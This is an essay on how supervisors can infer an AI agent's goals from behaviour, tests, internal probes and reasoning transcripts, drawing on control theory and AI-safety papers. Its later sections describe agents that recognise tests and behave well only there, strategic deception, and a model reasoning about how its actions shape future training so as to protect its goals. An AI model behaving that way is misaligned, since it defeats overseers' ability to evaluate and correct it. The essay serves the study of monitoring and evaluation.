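Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent has a particular harmful goal and a 99% chance that it has a particular harmless one. The agent then does a million routine things that are equally likely under both goals. Each action has a Bayes factor of 1, so the probability of the harmful goal is still 1%.

Then the agent does something that is 20 times as likely under the harmful goal as under a harmless one. The odds that it has the harmful goal rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. The probability isn't higher because harmless agents are much more common. Among 10,000 such agents, 100 would have the harmful goal. If 20% of those 100 and 1% of the other 9,900 do the suspicious thing, the supervisor will get 20 true alarms and 99 false ones.

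A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 80%, but only if it is independent of the first. If an outdated map could have caused both events, the second adds much less.

The factor of 20 is also partly a guess. A supervisor can estimate how often harmless agents do the suspicious thing by watching agents they trust, but usually has to guess how often a harmful agent would do it. The factor also depends on how common the other explanations are. If outdated maps are common enough that 5% of harmless agents do the suspicious thing, the Bayes factor falls from 20 to 4, and the probability that the agent is harmful rises only to about 4%.

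If a monitor reports only a probability, readers cannot tell where the number came from. After the million routine observations, 1% looks like a well-tested estimate, but it is still the probability the supervisor assumed at the start. A more useful report would give the identified set, which here contains both goals, and state that the observations so far do not favour either.

### Acting without knowing which explanation is right

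A supervisor who can't identify the cause may still know what to do if the same response is right under every remaining explanation. If the delivery robot is heading for a cliff, the supervisor should stop it whether the robot has a new destination or a false belief.

Control theory has a precise version of this idea. In *Data informativity*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019) consider an engineer who has a recording from an unknown linear system and wants a feedback rule that stabilizes the system, meaning that its state returns to zero from any starting point. Several systems may fit the recording, so the engineer can be sure of success only if a single rule stabilizes all of them. The data are called informative for stabilization if such a rule exists.

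One of their examples has two state variables, one input and a recording of only two steps:

| Step | State (x₁, x₂) | Input u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | −1 |
| 2 | (−0.25, 1) | – |

The system has six unknown coefficients and the recording gives four equations, so two coefficients remain free. In the true system, x₁ grows by 50% per step if nobody intervenes. But the recording also fits a system in which the input has no effect and the state settles by itself, so the engineer can't tell from the recording whether the controls are connected.

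Even so, the rule u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂ stabilizes every system that fits the recording. It works because it gives the recorded input, −1, at both steps, so under this rule every candidate system moves to the same next state at each step. Since the systems are linear and the two recorded states point in different directions, the candidates also move identically from every other state under the rule.

When the state always determined the action, a world model could learn only the combined matrix A + BK. That is enough for someone who only wants to keep using the same policy, but not for planning other actions. Similarly, a supervisor might have good reason to let an agent continue a familiar procedure in familiar conditions without knowing what the agent would do in other situations.

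There can be a good response to each explanation of the data but no single response that works for all of them. In another example from *Data informativity*, the state is a single number that starts at 0, and an input of 1 moves it to 1. Because the state started at 0, the recording doesn't show how much of the state carries over to the next step. If all of it carries over, a rule u = Kx, where u is the input and x is the state, stabilizes the system only when K is between −2 and 0. If it carries over with its sign reversed, K must be between 0 and 2. The engineer could stabilize either system if they knew which it was, but no value of K works for both.

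A monitor that is unsure what an agent is doing can't assume that pausing it is safe. If the agent is moving files, and may be either tidying them or removing them without permission, a pause does little harm in either case. But if the agent may be halfway through switching a hospital to backup power, and that harmless explanation is the true one, stopping it could be the most dangerous choice.

Van Waarde and colleagues show that finding the optimal stabilizing rule takes more information than finding one that merely works, and requires essentially the same data as identifying the system. An observer of a system without inputs also can't conclude that it is stable unless the data identify it completely. Otherwise, the data also fit some system that grows in a direction that the recorded states don't cover. All these results assume noise-free measurements and a linear system that doesn't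 change, and an agent that learns may violate the last assumption.

### Bounding the risk

When no response suits every explanation, a supervisor can still estimate how harmful an action might be. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' risk estimates can understate the risk if the correct member is in the minority. The highest estimate is never lower than the correct member's, but it may come from a member whose theory is barely credible. The paper's method therefore looks for the theory that gives the highest risk estimate among those that are still plausible.

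Suppose an action has a 50% chance of causing harm if the agent's goal is harmful and a 0.1% chance if the goal is harmless. If the probability of a harmful goal is 1%, the average risk is about 0.6%, so a guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 1% would allow this one.

The simpler of Bengio and colleagues' two methods multiplies each theory's probability by the risk it predicts, then uses the risk from the theory with the largest product. The products here are 0.005 for the harmful goal and about 0.001 for the harmless one, so the estimated risk is 50% and the guardrail blocks the action. They prove that, given enough independent observations from a fixed source, this estimate is never below the true risk.

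The proof assumes that different theories give different probabilities to the observations, so that the observations eventually favour the true theory. Two goals that predict the same routine behaviour violate that assumption. If the supervisor had initially given the harmful goal a probability of 0.1%, its product would be 0.0005, half that of the harmless goal. The method would then report a risk of 0.1% even if the true risk were 50%, and more routine observations would never correct the error.

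Their other method still works when theories make identical predictions or when observations depend on earlier ones. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest risk predicted by any remaining theory. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, there is at least a 1 − δ probability that the true theory always stays in the set. For a true theory with a prior of 1%, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005.

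This guarantee doesn't require identification. But routine observations never reduce the probability of the harmful goal, so that goal stays in the set and the guardrail keeps blocking every action that would be too risky if it were real. The supervisor also has to choose α without knowing the true theory's prior, and the guarantee offers no protection if the true theory was left out.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that chose among ten options for up to 25 steps. Each choice gave a reward, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. With a small α, the cautious guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every choice, so the agent earned little. With a large α, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, and sometimes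 it allowed more explosions while the agent earned less.

The permitted risk per action also matters. An agent that takes a 10% risk of an explosion at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of an explosion overall, so even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 10%. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it. A practical system would also need to estimate the probabilities with a neural network, and the proofs do not cover the network's errors.

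### Tests as informative inputs

A supervisor cannot use routine behaviour to distinguish two goals that lead to the same routine, but can create a situation in which they lead to different actions. *Optimal Input Design for Affine Model Discrimination with Applications in Intention-Aware Vehicles* (Ding, Harirchi and colleagues, 2017) treats fault diagnosis and inferring a driver's intention as the same problem. Each fault or intention corresponds to a model, and the task is to find the optimal input after which any possible recording fits only one model, whatever the noise and starting conditions.

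Suppose an autonomous car at a junction wants to know whether an approaching driver is attentive. The other car is travelling at 10 metres per second. If the autonomous car stays where it is, both kinds of driver continue at about the same speed. If it edges forward, an attentive driver brakes at 2 to 3 metres per second squared and a distracted one at no more than 0.5. With a speed sensor that may be off by 0.5 metres per second, the possible readings are:

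| Time after edging forward | Attentive driver | Distracted driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 8 to 9.5 | 9.25 to 10.5 |
| 1 second | 6.5 to 8.5 | 9 to 10.5 |

The ranges overlap after half a second but not after a full second, so the manoeuvre is certain to separate the two within a second. Ding and colleagues also let the moment of separation depend on the values of the uncertain quantities. An earlier method required the same moment in every case, which could make the input less efficient than it could be.

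Tests of an agent's goals work the same way, except that the results are usually probabilistic. In the earlier example, the agent had a 1% chance of having a harmful goal. Suppose each test gives it an opportunity that a harmful agent takes 20% of the time and a harmless one takes by mistake 1% of the time. A harmless agent is slightly more likely to pass one test (99% versus 80%), but ten independent passes reduce the probability of a harmful goal from 1% to 0.12%.

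That calculation assumes that the agent behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. If a harmful agent sometimes recognizes a test and then acts like a harmless one, a pass means less:

| Share of tests a harmful agent recognizes | Probability of a harmful goal after ten passes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12% |
| 90% | 0.83% |
| All | 1% |

If the agent recognizes 90% of tests, the supervisor would need about 110 tests to learn as much as from ten that the agent did not recognize. If it recognizes all of them, no number of passes would help, because the agent would produce the same results under either goal. The supervisor usually doesn't know how often the agent recognizes tests, and may not be able to tell from the results alone. A failure is still informative unless the agent recognizes every test.

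An agent may also behave differently in tests for reasons unrelated to a harmful goal. OpenAI describes what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how developers will evaluate or reward its behaviour. In one of its examples, a model may correctly recognize a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but fail because it wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience. OpenAI also reports that, late in training, some of this reasoning was so elaborate that its researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in a test. A test result therefore depends on what the agent wants, whether it thinks it is in a test, and what it thinks the test rewards, and different combinations of these can produce the same result.

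### Internal states as an extra sensor

A monitor could distinguish two possible causes of the delivery robot's movements by reading its map, but not from the movements alone. A language model has no such map, but a probe on its internal vectors might show whether it is trying to deceive someone. The probe would add an independent measurement if someone had established what it measures. PokeWorld's probes were easy to check because the simulator recorded each object's true mass, but nobody has a comparable record of a language model's intentions.

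*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that this lack of trustworthy labels is the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty.

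Misleading behaviour is not enough to show that an agent intends to deceive. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner about needing the toilet, but it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog changes tactics when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be producing a learned response without aiming to make Alice believe anything.

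Researchers often get examples of a model deceiving by placing it in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may treat this as an invitation to play a character. A prompt may also change what the model believes. If a model contradicts something it said in another conversation, it could be lying, or the new context could have persuaded it.

An alarm is evidence of strategic deception only if the detector fires more often on strategic deception than on honest answers. Suppose a detector fires on 90% of role-played lies and 5% of honest answers. If it also fires on 90% of strategic deception, an alarm raises the probability of deception from 1% to about 15%. If it fires on only 5% of strategic deception, the probability stays at 1%. The test on role-played lies doesn't show how often the detector fires on strategic deception.

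Smith and colleagues consider several replies. Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its motives, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could train a model to deceive, or collect cases from ordinary use, but they would face the same questions about motive and belief. A detector trained on simple deception might also work on strategic deception. This sort of generalization has often succeeded in machine learning, but researchers would need at least some reliable examples of strategic deception to confirm it here.

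Another reply is to take the labels from the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Smith and colleagues considered this sound for 2025 models but doubted it would remain a complete solution. Later events support both parts of that judgement. Levine notes that the researchers who investigated the July 2026 hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, relied on written transcripts of the AI agents' reasoning. But newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

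Unlike the dog's owner, researchers can test a language model on many slightly different versions of a scene and see which changes alter its behaviour. Smith and colleagues expect that even an imperfect detector could reduce risk if it has any signal at all, for example by flagging cases that need a closer look.

### Good conduct in training

In October 2026, Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), which describes a case where a model's written reasoning makes its behaviour harder to interpret. While reviewing transcripts of standard evaluations of the language model GLM-5.3, Højmark and Newman noticed that it occasionally considered how its actions might affect its own later training or that of future models. For example, it sometimes reasoned that a misaligned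 action, one that goes against what its developers want, could become more likely in future if training reinforced it. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the tasks did not mention training.

Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. It matters because good conduct during training is compatible with more than one goal, at least for a model that expects training to change it:

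| What the model wants | If it expects its actions to affect training | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| What its developers intended, now and in future | Behaves as intended | Behaves as intended |
| Something else, now and in future | May behave as intended, so that training leaves its goal alone | May pursue its own goal |
| Reward in training | Does whatever it expects training to reward | Unclear |

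In the transcripts that Højmark and Newman describe, GLM-5.3 seems to belong in the first row, because it appears to think its developers intended the goals it is protecting. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve misaligned goals. Finding such reasoning does little to show which of the first two rows a model belongs in, because a model in either would have a motive for it. The content of the reasoning is better evidence, as long as the model describes its goals accurately.

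The transcripts do weaken a different inference. If a model never considers the consequences of training, a supervisor has less reason to suspect that it behaves well in order to influence them. Once a model is known to reason about those consequences, even occasionally, the supervisor has to take the second row more seriously when judging its behavior in training, though this doesn't make the second row likely.

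Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of metagaming and the pursuit of reward during reinforcement learning. They want researchers to look for it throughout training, not just in the finished model, and urge developers who find it to say so publicly. Records from earlier stages could help explain the model's good conduct. If that conduct began before the model reasoned about training, the reasoning can't have caused it, but the model may have been reasoning that way earlier without writing it down.
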